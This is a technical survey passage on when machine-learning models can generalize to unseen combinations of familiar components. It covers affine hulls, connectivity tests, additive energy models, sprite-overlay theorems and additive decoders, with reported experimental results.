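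Another candidate is the model's internal code, which has the advantage of describing what the model computes with. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, used it to reassess Marcus's argument. They agree that networks fail on new items if each item, or each yes-or-no property, has its own input unit. But they also represented each item as a list of ten numbers, either random or adjusted by earlier training, and trained a network to decide whether two items were the same. After somewhat more than 1,000 examples, the network was almost perfect on items that had not appeared in training. New items used the same ten input units as the old ones, so they didn't rely on untrained connections.

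Geiger and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on sequences with the pattern ABA, which is closer to the blicket task. The network predicted a list of numbers rather than choosing from a fixed set of output units, and the item whose list was closest counted as its answer. It could therefore produce items it had never produced before, and it learned the pattern.

Modern language models also represent each token, a word or piece of a word, by a list of numbers, but a version of the blicket problem remains. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) trains models on one set of symbols and tests them on another. Some tasks only require a model to tell AA from AB, while others require it to output the new symbol itself, as in predicting the output of print("dog").

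In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found one reason why unseen symbols cause problems for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B" and tested them with new variable names. During training, the lists of numbers representing unseen tokens became almost identical, so the model could hardly distinguish the new variables.

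They prove that this happens under standard training with weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Each training step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' output weights by at most 1 − λη + ηr²p, where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, r is a limit on the size of the network's internal features, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on a training example. Once the model fits the data well, p is close to zero, so the multiplier is below 1 and the distance keeps shrinking.

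The same collapse appears in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 deliberately unused tokens. Lazić and colleagues overcame the problem in their small transformers by adding a direct route for copying tokens, training on more varied symbols, and freezing or regularly resetting the numbers that represent the tokens.

A model's code is therefore the best guide to what that model will do, but a poor basis for a general definition, because the same test could be recombination for one model and extrapolation for another, and the label could change during training. After the test, a researcher could also easily search for a code in which every success looks like recombination.

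The components are usually human concepts, because people want to know whether a model can handle what they consider a new combination of familiar things. Benchmarks with colours and shapes test this. But people divide the world differently from one another, as English and Japanese speakers do with the sounds r and l. Human categories can also be a poor guide to the data, as with the two brands of painkiller.

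The best way to define a component depends on the question. The generating process matters most when asking whether the data determine an answer, the learned code when predicting how a particular model will behave, and human concepts when judging whether the model generalizes as people expect.

### Turning an unseen value into an unseen combination

Researchers can also choose the components to make a problem easier. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) does this for values outside the training range, turning extrapolation into recombination. Suppose a model has trained on inputs from 0 to 10 and must predict the output for 13. The method can rewrite 13 as 8 + 5, where 8 is a training input, called the anchor, and 5 is a difference between two training inputs, such as 4 and 9. Only the pair is new, because an anchor of 8 never occurred with a difference above 2 in training.

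During training, the model takes pairs of training points and learns to predict the output at one point from the other point and the difference between them. At test time, it chooses a training point whose difference from the new input is close to one seen in training. With training inputs from 0 to 10, the largest difference seen in training is 10, so the method can reach 20 but not 21. Netanyahu and colleagues found this limit in an experiment, where predictions stayed accurate up to one width of the training range beyond its edge.

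Rewriting 13 as 8 + 5 does not determine the output by itself. The method also needs a low-rank condition, which says that the output is a sum of a small number of products. Each product multiplies a function of the difference d by a function of the anchor a:

h(a + d) = f₁(d)g₁(a) + … + fₚ(d)gₚ(a)

The outputs can be arranged in a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor. The table's rank is the smallest number of products, each a function of the row times a function of the column, that sum to the table.

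The function 2ˣ needs only one product, since 2 to the power of a + d is 2ᵈ times 2ᵃ. Three outputs from the training range are then enough to find the output at 13:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 1 | h(2) = 4 | h(9) = 512 |
| Difference 5 | h(6) = 64 | h(13) = ? |

With a single product, the rows are proportional, so the missing value is 64 × 512 / 4 = 8,192, which is 2¹³. For the function x², the three known values are 4, 81 and 36, and the same calculation gives 729 instead of the correct 169. The calculation fails because (a + d)² = a² + 2ad + d² needs three products. A table with more rows and columns can handle this, but only if the model includes the extra products and the data are varied enough to determine them.

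Netanyahu and colleagues therefore add two conditions. The training data must cover every part of the table except the block being predicted, and the functions in the products must vary enough within the covered part. If all the conditions hold, the test error is at most the training error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴), where κ describes how well the training data cover the table, M is a limit on the size of the outputs, and σ describes how much the functions vary. The multiplier is at least 65, so the guarantee is useful only if the training error is very small.

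In experiments, the method extrapolated accurately on repeating functions but was much less effective on polynomials. It also helped a simulated robot push objects to goals on the opposite side of the training area, with an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the best other method. On the easier task of just reaching a goal, a simple linear model did equally well.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of components matters. The function has two inputs and two outputs, and its values form a tile of random numbers. Moving six units along either input repeats the tile with the sign of one output reversed. The test looks like recombination of the two original inputs, but a model that multiplied functions of those inputs failed because the table of values had no low-rank structure in them. Rewriting the inputs as anchors and differences revealed a low-rank structure, and a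 version of the method that learned which points to compare extrapolated successfully.

*Compositional Conservatism* (2024), a paper on learning to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, interprets the method as a special case of Wiedemer and colleagues' framework. In this interpretation, the components are processed by the functions of the anchor and the difference, and the sum of products is the composition rule.

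The method still depends on someone choosing a representation in which differences are meaningful. Subtracting 4 from 9 gives the same useful quantity, 5, as subtracting 8 from 13. It is much less clear what subtracting one photograph from another should give. Netanyahu and colleagues leave open how to learn a suitable representation for such data.

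## When the seen combinations determine the unseen one

If colour and shape each add a fixed amount to the price, the price of a blue square follows from the prices of a red circle, a red square and a blue circle. That assumption is not enough if the training data lack the necessary combinations. For additive rules, the affine hull gives an exact test of which unseen combinations the data determine.

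### The affine hull

The affine hull of a set of points contains every weighted sum of them whose weights sum to one. Unlike the convex hull, it allows negative weights, so it has no edges. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and that of three points is a whole plane unless they lie on one line.

The blue square lies in the affine hull of the three training combinations. With the one-hot coordinates in the order red, blue, square, circle:

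blue circle − red circle + red square = (0, 1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The result is the code for a blue square. The weights are 1, −1 and 1, which sum to one. At least one weight must be negative, because under this code no unseen combination lies in the convex hull of the seen ones.

An additive function has the form f(colour, shape) = g(colour) + h(shape). Applying the same weights to its outputs gives:

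[g(blue) + h(circle)] − [g(red) + h(circle)] + [g(red) + h(square)] = g(blue) + h(square)

The contributions of red and circle cancel, which leaves the output for a blue square. This works for any g and h, so there is no need to find them separately. They can't be determined separately from the data anyway, because adding 5 to every colour's contribution and subtracting 5 from every shape's leaves all the outputs unchanged.

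The affine hull also contains points that are not combinations, such as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), a square that is half red and half blue. Mahajan and colleagues therefore define the discrete affine hull, which contains only the combinations whose one-hot codes lie in the affine hull.

If the pharmacologist writes doses as plain numbers instead of a one-hot code, the affine hull of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the whole plane, including (1.3, 0.2), which has weights of −0.5, 1.3 and 0.2. But those weights give the right response only if the response changes in a straight line with each dose. A one-hot code gives every dose its own coordinate, so a drug's effect can follow any curve, but an unmeasured dose such as 1.3 lies outside the affine hull.

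### Sum, OR and XOR

Even when an unseen combination lies in the affine hull of the seen ones, they don't determine its output unless the composition rule is additive. Suppose two inputs can each be 0 or 1, and training shows that f(0, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1. At least three familiar rules fit these data but give different values for f(1, 1). Adding the inputs gives 2, OR (1 if at least one input is 1) gives 1, and XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) gives 0.

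| Inputs | In training? | Sum | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, the missing combination is in the product set and the range box, outside the convex hull and inside the affine hull. Calling it interpolation or extrapolation therefore doesn't determine whether the answer is 2, 1 or 0.

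Infinitely many rules fit the three training examples, since a + b + kab matches them for every k. The last term is zero whenever either input is zero, so k affects only the missing example, where both inputs are 1 and the formula gives 2 + k. The sum, OR and XOR correspond to k = 0, −1 and −2. The missing input lies in the affine hull of the training inputs, but this guarantees an answer only if we assume that the rule is additive, which sets k to 0.

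### The connectivity test for two factors

With two factors, a drawing replaces the search for weights. It has a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line between a colour and a shape if training contains that combination. For an additive rule, the training data determine an unseen combination exactly when a path of lines connects its colour to its shape.

In the toy example, the path is blue – circle – red – square, and its lines are the blue circle, the red circle and the red square. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives the blue square. Each dot in the middle of a path belongs to one line with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so its contribution cancels.

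Longer paths work the same way. If training contains red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles and green triangles, then a path leads from green to square through triangle, blue, circle and red:

green square = green triangle − blue triangle + blue circle − red circle + red square

These five combinations connect all six dots, so they determine all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes.

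The test fails if training contains only the combinations (1, 1) and (2, 2). Wright (2012), in *Connectedness of rows/columns of a matrix*, a message to a statistics mailing list, gives this as the simplest case in which a model can't separate the effects of two factors. Suppose a red square costs 3 dollars and a blue circle costs 6, but the prices of a red circle and a blue square are unknown. If colour and shape each add a fixed amount, the two unknown prices must total 9 dollars, but they could be 1 and 8, or 4 and 5. All four components are familiar, yet seeing more red squares and blue circles would not help. The price of one red circle would be enough to determine the price of a blue square.

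Statisticians knew this test long before machine-learning researchers did. *Algebraic solutions to the connectivity problem for m-way layouts* calls it the "well-known connectivity condition" and describes it as being able to walk from any row of a table to any other by stepping on columns. The *introduction to the connected package*, a guide to statistical software, gives an example in which two herds of animals have no genotype in common with the other two, so the data cannot give the effect of every herd. Guidance from the Government of British Columbia recommends connected designs for experiments in which each block of land receives only some of the treatments, and adds that the analysis requires the interaction between blocks and treatments to be negligible.

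Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a related result for continuous features. They show that models that add up a separate function of each feature can extrapolate to new combinations if each feature's own distribution stays roughly the same and the features' covariance is well-conditioned, meaning that no feature is nearly a linear function of the others. Seeing only (1, 1) and (2, 2) severely violates the covariance condition, because each factor then predicts the other perfectly.

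### How many combinations are enough

An additive function of m factors with d values each has m(d − 1) + 1 unknown numbers. One is the output for a baseline combination, and the rest are the effects of switching each factor from its baseline value to one of its d − 1 other values. Each seen combination gives one equation, so fewer than m(d − 1) + 1 combinations cannot determine all the others. That many are enough if they consist of the baseline and every combination that differs from it in only one factor.

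Two factors with ten values each have 100 combinations, and 19 of them can determine the rest. With five such factors, 46 of the 100,000 combinations can be enough. With two values per factor, the formula gives m + 1, which matches the 21 training conditions that Aragam and colleagues need for 20 hidden quantities.

Which combinations are in the training data matters more than how many there are. Suppose training contains every combination of the first nine colours with the first nine shapes, plus the tenth colour with the tenth shape. That is 82 of the 100 combinations, and every component is familiar. But no path connects the tenth colour to any of the first nine shapes, so the data determine none of the 18 missing combinations. A random choice of 19 combinations is also unlikely to determine the rest. Of the about 1.3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 19 from 100, 10¹⁸ connect all the colours and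 shapes, which is less than one in a hundred.

The choice of combinations also affects the error in each estimate. If each measurement has an independent error of the same size, the variance of an estimate is proportional to the number of lines in its path. When each of the 19 combinations has the baseline colour or the baseline shape, every missing combination has a path of three lines, like the blue square. If the 19 combinations instead form one long chain, the path between its two ends has 19 lines, so the estimate for that pair has 19 times the variance of a single measurement.

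A minimal training set also provides no evidence that the rule is additive, because an additive model with 19 free numbers can fit any 19 connected measurements perfectly. Additional combinations can test whether it is additive by creating a second path between the same two dots. If the estimates from the two paths differ by more than random error can explain, the rule is not additive.

*Branching Fixed Effects* (2025) uses separate paths to measure uncertainty in economic models that add an effect for each worker to an effect for each firm. Workers who change jobs connect the firms. The method divides these connections into non-overlapping sets, each large enough to estimate all the effects, and so produces several independent estimates.

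With three or more factors, every pair of factors can pass the connectivity test even when the seen combinations don't determine the unseen one. Suppose a small red circle costs 1 dollar, a large red square 3 and a large blue circle 6. Every pair of factors passes, but a large blue square costs 8 dollars if large size adds nothing to the price and 6 if it adds 2 dollars. The three known prices can't determine four unknown numbers, which are the base price and the amounts added by large size, blue colour and square shape.

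Adding the price of a small blue square to the training set would determine the price of the large blue square. It is half the sum of the prices of the large red square, the large blue circle and the small blue square, minus half the price of the small red circle. Any two of these four combinations differ in more than one factor, so they can't be connected by changing one factor at a time. *Algebraic solutions to the connectivity problem* describes the case of more than two factors as unsolved "in some sense". A computer can still check any particular training set by solving linear equations for the weights, but no rule based on single-factor changes is as simple as the one for two factors.

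### Additive effects behind the output

A photograph of a waterbird on land is not the sum of a picture of a bird and a picture of land, because the bird hides part of the background. Few interesting outputs are sums, but a quantity underlying them may be.

von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, apply this idea to gene knockouts, which disable chosen genes in a cell. In their model, each knockout shifts some hidden variables by a fixed amount, the shifts add, and an unknown function turns the hidden variables into measurements. They label an experiment by a list of 0s and 1s that records which genes are disabled. Their theorem says that the data determine the distribution of measurements for a new label if it lies in the affine hull of the training labels. Data on untreated cells and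 each single knockout therefore determine the double knockouts, since (1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 0).

The theorem also requires that the unknown function be smooth and invertible, that the hidden variables follow a normal distribution, and that the training knockouts shift them in every direction. These conditions are hard to check in a real cell. On real data from combined knockouts, the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues did better than earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as a linear version of itself.

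They also show why an unseen component is a different problem. Suppose the training data cover untreated cells and the first two knockouts, and the third knockout shifts the hidden variables exactly as the first two do together. The data are enough to recover the hidden variables, but the third knockout's label doesn't link it to the other two, so its effect remains unknown.

Mahajan and colleagues place the sum in an energy, a number that is low for likely inputs and high for unlikely ones. For a picture x with factor values z₁ to zₘ, they assume:

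p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / Z(z)

They call this an additive energy distribution. In the bird example, one energy measures how badly a picture fits the type of bird, and the other how badly it fits the background. A likely picture has to fit both. The normalizing constant Z(z) makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to one.

This is less restrictive than building a picture by adding together one image per factor. The colour, shape and size of a single object can each have their own energy, even though they don't add up pixel by pixel. The model also allows many different pictures for the same combination.

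One of their examples has four groups of points in the plane, each following a round normal distribution, with centres at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Training leaves out the last group. Multiplying the densities of the second and third groups, dividing by the density of the first and rescaling gives a normal distribution centred at (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which is exactly the missing group.

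The weights of the affine hull apply to the energies, so the missing distribution does not have to be a weighted sum of the training distributions. Applying the weights to the densities would not work, because adding the second and third densities and subtracting the first gives a negative number near (1, 1), and a density cannot be negative.

### Why the guarantee stops at the affine hull

Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model of this form matches the true distribution for every training combination, it also matches for every combination in the discrete affine hull. The proof has four steps:

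1. Since the two distributions match on a training combination, the model's total energy there equals the true total energy plus a constant that doesn't depend on the picture.
2. The total energy of a new combination in the hull is a weighted sum of the total energies of training combinations. The weights are the same for the model and for the truth.
3. The model's total energy for the new combination therefore also equals the true one plus a constant.
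4. Adding a constant to the energy of every picture multiplies all the unnormalized probabilities by the same number. The normalizing constant cancels this out, so the distributions match.

They prove that a perfect fit to the training data guarantees nothing outside the hull. With two factors, a disconnected graph splits into separate blocks. Within one block, we can add any function of the picture to the energy of every value of the first factor and subtract it from the energy of every value of the second. Each combination in the block contains one value of each factor, so its total energy stays the same.

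A combination that takes its first value from this block and its second from another block does change. A suitable function can give that combination almost any distribution and still match the training data perfectly. This is the same ambiguity as in the price example, where the prices could be 1 and 8 dollars or 4 and 5 dollars. Mahajan and colleagues write out the proof for two factors, but the idea extends to more. For any combination outside the hull, some change to the energies affects that combination without affecting any training combination.

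They also ask how large a random training set must be. After at least 2c(md + d log d) random draws, with repeats allowed, the discrete affine hull of the drawn combinations contains all dᵐ combinations with probability greater than 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. For five factors with ten values each (m = 5, d = 10), a 90% guarantee (c = 10) takes about 1,460 draws by this formula, compared with 100,000 possible combinations.

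The proof tracks how the affine hull grows. Each draw from outside the current hull adds one dimension, and there are m(d − 1) dimensions to fill. While the hull contains less than half of all combinations, a new dimension takes at most two draws on average. The last dimensions take longer because fewer combinations lie outside the hull, which accounts for the d log d term.

The bound is loose for small problems. For two factors with ten values each, it gives about 860 draws, although only 100 combinations exist. It is useful because it grows slowly. Adding a factor multiplies the number of combinations by d but adds only 2cd to the bound.

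### Withholding a group from real data

To use the theorem directly, a model would have to learn the probability of every possible picture, and the normalizing constant makes that impractical. Mahajan and colleagues developed compositional risk minimization, which avoids this problem for classifiers that predict factor values from an input.

The method first trains a network to predict the combination of factors, using one energy per factor value and one adjustable number, or bias, per combination in place of the normalizing constant. Training doesn't fit the bias of an unseen combination, so the second step calculates it from the learned energies by averaging over the training inputs. The method also replaces the training frequencies of the combinations with those expected in the test, or with equal frequencies if those are unknown.

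The method gives the correct probabilities if the energies are additive, the first step is perfect, the test frequencies are right, and the test stays inside the discrete affine hull. Standard training on combinations has no second step. It learns that an unseen combination has zero probability, which is correct for the training data but wrong for the test.

The experiments used six datasets, each with a class to predict and a second factor that tends to accompany it:

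- **Waterbirds:** the type of bird, with land or water behind it.
- **CelebA:** whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, with gender as the second factor.
- **MetaShift:** cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors.
- **MultiNLI:** whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, with or without negation words.
- **CivilComments:** whether an online comment is toxic, with one of eight demographic groups.
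- **NICO++:** 60 classes of object in six contexts.

For the first five datasets, Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination, or group, from the training and validation data and tested on all groups, repeating this with each group removed in turn. Removing one combination from a complete table leaves the graph connected, so the missing group is always in the discrete affine hull. The NICO++ training data already lacked 23 of the 360 groups, so the researchers only had to remove those groups from the validation data.

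The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, which is a model's accuracy on the test group where it is least accurate, averaged over the choices of withheld group. Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small group.

| Dataset | Standard training, nothing withheld | Standard training, group withheld | New method, nothing withheld | New method, group withheld | New method without the calculated bias, group withheld |
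|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 | 43.0 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 55.7 |
| CelebA | 52.0 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 58.9 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 58.7 | 30.4 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 31.0 |

The new method did better than standard training on every dataset, but unseen combinations explain only part of the difference. On CelebA, standard training reached 52.0% with all groups present, because it also does badly on groups that are rare in training. Withholding a group lowered its score by another 13 points, compared with about 7 for the new method. On NICO++, the 5-point gap is small relative to the standard errors, which are 4.3 for the new method and 2.3 for standard training.

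MultiNLI provides the clearest evidence about recombination. Standard training did reasonably well with all groups present but fell by about 60 points when one was missing. In one version, every contradiction in the training data contained a negation word. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the new method reached 63.5%. Both methods had the same training data, which determine the missing group if the energies are additive, but standard training did not use this structure.

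The last column shows how much the second step contributes. Removing the calculated bias while keeping the energies and the adjustment for group frequencies lowered worst-group accuracy by 9 to 28 points. The model therefore has to allow for an unseen group and also use the right normalizing constant for it.

Competing methods designed for rare groups came closer to the new method than standard training did. The best of them reached 77.3% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on MultiNLI, just behind the new method, but only 67.8% on CelebA. The lead grew when Mahajan and colleagues added glasses, hats and earrings as factors to CelebA, making 32 groups. The new method then reached 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for the best competitor and 0.9% for standard training. Standard training had scored 0% on this version even when no groups were withheld, so its result is weak evidence about unseen groups.

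Before these experiments, all the networks had trained on other images or text, which may have contained the withheld combinations. This applies equally to every method, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the scores may overstate how well a network trained only on the listed data would recombine components.

The method requires labels for every factor in the training data, including those it does not predict. Its remaining errors could come from imperfect training or from components whose effects on the energy are not additive, and the accuracy figures can't show which.

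## When components interact

Suppose a model has to learn the function f(x, y) = xy from three values: f(2, 3) = 6, f(4, 3) = 12 and f(2, 5) = 10. The numbers 4 and 5 have each occurred, but not together. The correct value of f(4, 5) is 20, but assuming that the function is additive gives 12 + 10 − 6 = 16.

The missing 4 is the interaction, the part of the output that adding separate contributions cannot produce. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026) define it in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* as the output for the combination, minus the outputs for each change made alone, plus the output for the starting point. Here that is 20 − 12 − 10 + 6 = 4. For an additive function, the interaction is zero whichever values we choose.

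Taking logarithms removes this interaction because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log 12 + log 10 − log 6 = log 20. Whether two components interact therefore depends on the scale used to measure the output. Lachapelle and colleagues apply the same idea to image generators. If the output is a known one-to-one function of a sum, such as its exponential, we can invert that function and treat the result as additive.

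Pharmacologists use a standard model called Bliss independence to predict the combined effect of two drugs that act independently. Suppose one drug stops 50% of cells from growing and another stops 60%. The second drug also stops 60% of the cells that the first one missed, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the cells keep growing and the combined effect is 80%. Adding the two effects would give an impossible 110%, but the logarithms of the unaffected fractions do add, because the fractions multiply.

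The pharmacologist can't tell from single-drug data which scale is right, because the data fit both 1 + x + 2y, which is additive as it stands, and (1 + x)(1 + 2y), whose logarithm is additive.

Some interactions remain however the output is rescaled. XOR gives 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for the other two inputs. If a rescaling g made it additive, g(0) + g(0) would equal g(1) + g(1). Then g(0) would equal g(1), and the new scale would no longer distinguish the two outputs.

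### When the composition rule is known

Changing the scale is one way to use knowledge of how components combine. Wiedemer and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers combination rules that no change of scale makes additive. Their pictures each contain two small figures, or sprites. Five numbers give each sprite's horizontal position, vertical position, shape, size and colour. The component functions draw the sprites from these numbers, and the composition function then lays the front drawing over the back one.

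One theorem concerns a model that has the correct composition function but must learn the component functions. If the model matches the true process perfectly on the training data, and those data meet two conditions, it also matches the process on new combinations.

The first is compositional support, which means that every test input lies inside the product set. A component here is the whole description of a sprite, so if the test includes a small red triangle, training must have included one in the same position. Separate examples of something red, something small and something triangular are not enough.

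The second condition, sufficient support, is that the training combinations reveal enough about each component function. Multiplication shows why this is a separate requirement. Suppose we know that the output is φ₁(a) × φ₂(b), but we don't know either function. If training varies each number while keeping the other at 0, and every output is 0, then ab fits the data and so does 3ab. If training keeps the other number at 1 instead, the data determine every combination:

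f(a, b) = f(a, 1) × f(1, b) / f(1, 1)

Both designs include every value of a and every value of b, so both have compositional support, but only the second gives enough information to predict the products.

The proof of the theorem recovers the component functions from derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes:

1. The training data show how the output changes when one component changes slightly and the others stay fixed.
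2. By the chain rule, this change is the product of two things: how strongly the output responds to the component function, and how fast the component function itself changes. For multiplication, ∂f/∂a = φ₂(b) × φ₁′(a).
3. The composition function is known, so the proof can solve for the second part, φ₁′(a), unless the first part is zero. It solves the equations for all the components together, because φ₂(b) is unknown too.
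4. Adding up the small changes gives the component function itself, apart from its starting value. The theorem therefore assumes one training point where the model's component functions are already correct.
5. Putting the recovered functions into the composition function gives the output for any new combination.

The model trains on pictures in the usual way, without carrying out these steps. The proof shows that if it fits the training pictures perfectly, it must also be right about the new combinations.

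Sufficient support matters in step 3. A picture has many pixels, so the response in step 2 is a matrix instead of a single number. If the front sprite hides a pixel of the back sprite, changing that pixel has no effect on the picture, so the matrix has a column of zeros. A pixel can be hidden in one training picture as long as another picture shows the same back sprite with that pixel visible. Formally, for each component there must be a finite set of training points that share it, and the sum of their matrices must have full rank, so that no part of the component stays hidden.

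A thin diagonal support breaks this condition. Suppose the two sprites always have nearly the same position in training, so that the combinations form a narrow strip along the diagonal of the space of possible pairs. Each sprite still appears in every position, but the front one always covers much of the back one. The training images never show the covered part, which becomes visible in the test when the sprites move apart. A wider strip lets the front sprite move far enough to uncover every pixel of the back sprite at least once.

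### The sprite experiment

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with two kinds of network, each trained on 100,000 pictures. Both drew a picture from the true descriptions of its sprites. The ordinary network produced the whole picture at once. The other drew each sprite separately and combined the drawings with a smooth version of the overlay rule. The two networks had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

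In the main test, where only one sprite varied at a time, the front sprite had two fixed forms instead of one, so it didn't always hide the same part of the back sprite. The table gives R² over all combinations, averaged over five runs. A perfect drawing scores 1, and always drawing the average picture scores 0.

| Training pictures | Network | R² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| random combinations | ordinary | 0.931 |
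| random combinations | overlay rule built in | 0.957 |
| one sprite fixed at a time | ordinary | −0.500 |
| one sprite fixed at a time | overlay rule built in | 0.951 |
| diagonal strip, wide enough | overlay rule built in | 0.945 |
| one sprite fixed at a time, with some positions missing | overlay rule built in | 0.895 |
| diagonal strip, too thin | overlay rule built in | 0.589 |

The ordinary network could draw the sprites well, as its score after random training shows. When it was trained with one sprite fixed at a time, it still scored 0.948 on new pictures of the same kind, but on all combinations it did worse than if it had always drawn the average picture.

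The last two rows each break one condition. Leaving out some positions removes compositional support, and the errors were concentrated at those positions. The thin strip removes sufficient support, and its score varied a lot between runs. The network's error with the thin strip was about 2.5 times as large as with the wider strip on the training pictures, but more than seven times as large over all combinations, so poor fitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

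A further version shows that the conditions are stricter than necessary. In it, each sprite's drawing also had a transparency value for every pixel. No training set can then have sufficient support, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel never affects the picture. The network couldn't learn those colours, but it still scored 0.979 because it didn't need them to produce the picture.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a model that fits the training data almost perfectly. Wiedemer and colleagues leave open how a small training error would limit the error on new combinations.

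### Learning the components from pictures

The networks in the sprite experiment received the description of each sprite. Lachapelle and colleagues study a harder case, where the model receives only pictures and has to find the components itself. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder's picture matches the original more closely.

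Their decoder is additive, meaning that it divides the code into blocks, produces a separate image from each block, and adds the images pixel by pixel. They prove that if such a model reproduces its training pictures perfectly, each block of the code corresponds to one true block of factors, such as the position of one ball, although the model may number the blocks differently and measure position on a different scale. The decoder then also produces the correct picture for every combination in the product set.

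The proof requires each object's image to depend on its factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way. A program could draw the two balls from their heights, or from their average height m and the difference d between their heights. If every pixel were a linear function of the heights, both descriptions would be additive and would fit the pictures equally well. But suppose the brightness of some pixel depends on the square of the first ball's height, m + d/2. That square is m² + md + d²/4, which contains the interaction md, so an additive decoder can't use m and d as its blocks. This helps to single out the heights.

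The training support must also be connected. Otherwise the first block could represent the left ball in one region and the right ball in another. Experiments with separated regions gave worse results.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and ordinary decoders on pictures of two balls that were never both in the upper half. Both decoders reproduced the training pictures with small errors. The researchers then scored how closely each model's codes followed the balls' true heights, out of 100. On pictures with both balls in the upper half, the additive model scored 89.5 and the ordinary one 73.7, averaged over ten runs. Only the additive decoder could draw such pictures.

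The guarantee does not cover pictures where one object hides another. Practical models of objects usually handle this with masks that assign each pixel to an object. The masks depend on all the objects at once, so the decoders in these models aren't additive.

### A decoder that recombines and an encoder that doesn't

An autoencoder can fail on new combinations even when its decoder can render them correctly. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, trained an autoencoder with an additive decoder on pictures of two sprites that never overlap. Given the right codes, the decoder rendered unseen combinations correctly. But the encoder produced the wrong codes for pictures of those combinations, so the full model failed to reproduce them.

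Training only makes the encoder undo the decoder on the training pictures. An additive decoder treats a sprite the same way whatever its partner is, but the encoder receives the whole picture at once, and nothing in its structure prevents a new partner from changing the code for a familiar sprite.

The researchers repaired this with a consistency penalty. During training, the model takes the codes of two training pictures and swaps blocks between them, which gives a code for a new combination. The decoder draws the new picture, and the encoder then has to recover the swapped code from it. The penalty is the squared distance between the code that went in and the code that came out:

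‖encoder(decoder(z′)) − z′‖²

Here z′ is the swapped code. The model generates its own training examples of unseen combinations, which helps only because the decoder already renders them correctly.

They also tried the repair on Slot Attention, a widely used model that gives each object its own block, or slot. All versions scored an R² of 0.99 on pictures of the training kind. On unseen combinations, the scores were:

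- 0.71 for the standard model
- 0.72 with an additive decoder
- 0.79 with the consistency penalty as well
- 0.92 when the encoder also started from fixed values instead of random ones

Using the additive decoder alone hardly changed the score because the encoder still produced the wrong codes, even though the decoder could now draw the new combinations. Labeling the whole task as either interpolation or extrapolation would hide this difference between the encoder and the decoder.

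The theorem behind the repair assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, so it doesn't cover scenes with shadows, reflections or occlusion. In more complicated pictures, random swapping could also produce nonsense, such as a scene with two backgrounds.

### Learning an interaction from data

All the guarantees so far depend on knowing the composition rule, or at least that it is additive. Another approach is to allow some unknown interaction but limit its form. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, prove a recombination result for functions that add a separate function of each component and a polynomial of limited degree that mixes them. Their proofs go up to degree two. With one number per component, such a function looks like this:

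f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c × ab

Multiplication belongs to this class, with g and h equal to zero and c equal to 1. The three values at the start of this section can't determine c, but a complete square of combinations can. Suppose training also includes f(1, 1) = 1, f(2, 1) = 2 and f(1, 3) = 3. Together with f(2, 3) = 6, they give an interaction of 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. In this class, the interaction is c times the change in a times the change in b. Here a changes by 1 and b changes by 2, so c = 1. From (2, 3) to (4, 5), both numbers change by 2, so the interaction is 4. Adding it to the additive prediction of 16 gives f(4, 5) = 20.

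The result therefore needs some training data in which both components vary together, but these data can come from a small region. The result fails if the true interaction has a higher degree, such as a²b, though Brady and colleagues expect that similar proofs would work for higher degrees. Their experiments test whether a model separates the objects in a picture, but don't test recombination.

Šola and colleagues go further and learn interactions from data in which only one factor is ever active. They use the variation in responses from person to person or from cell to cell as a second source of information. Without it, such data could not distinguish the pharmacologist's two formulas, which give only one response per dose and make the same predictions whenever a single factor is active.

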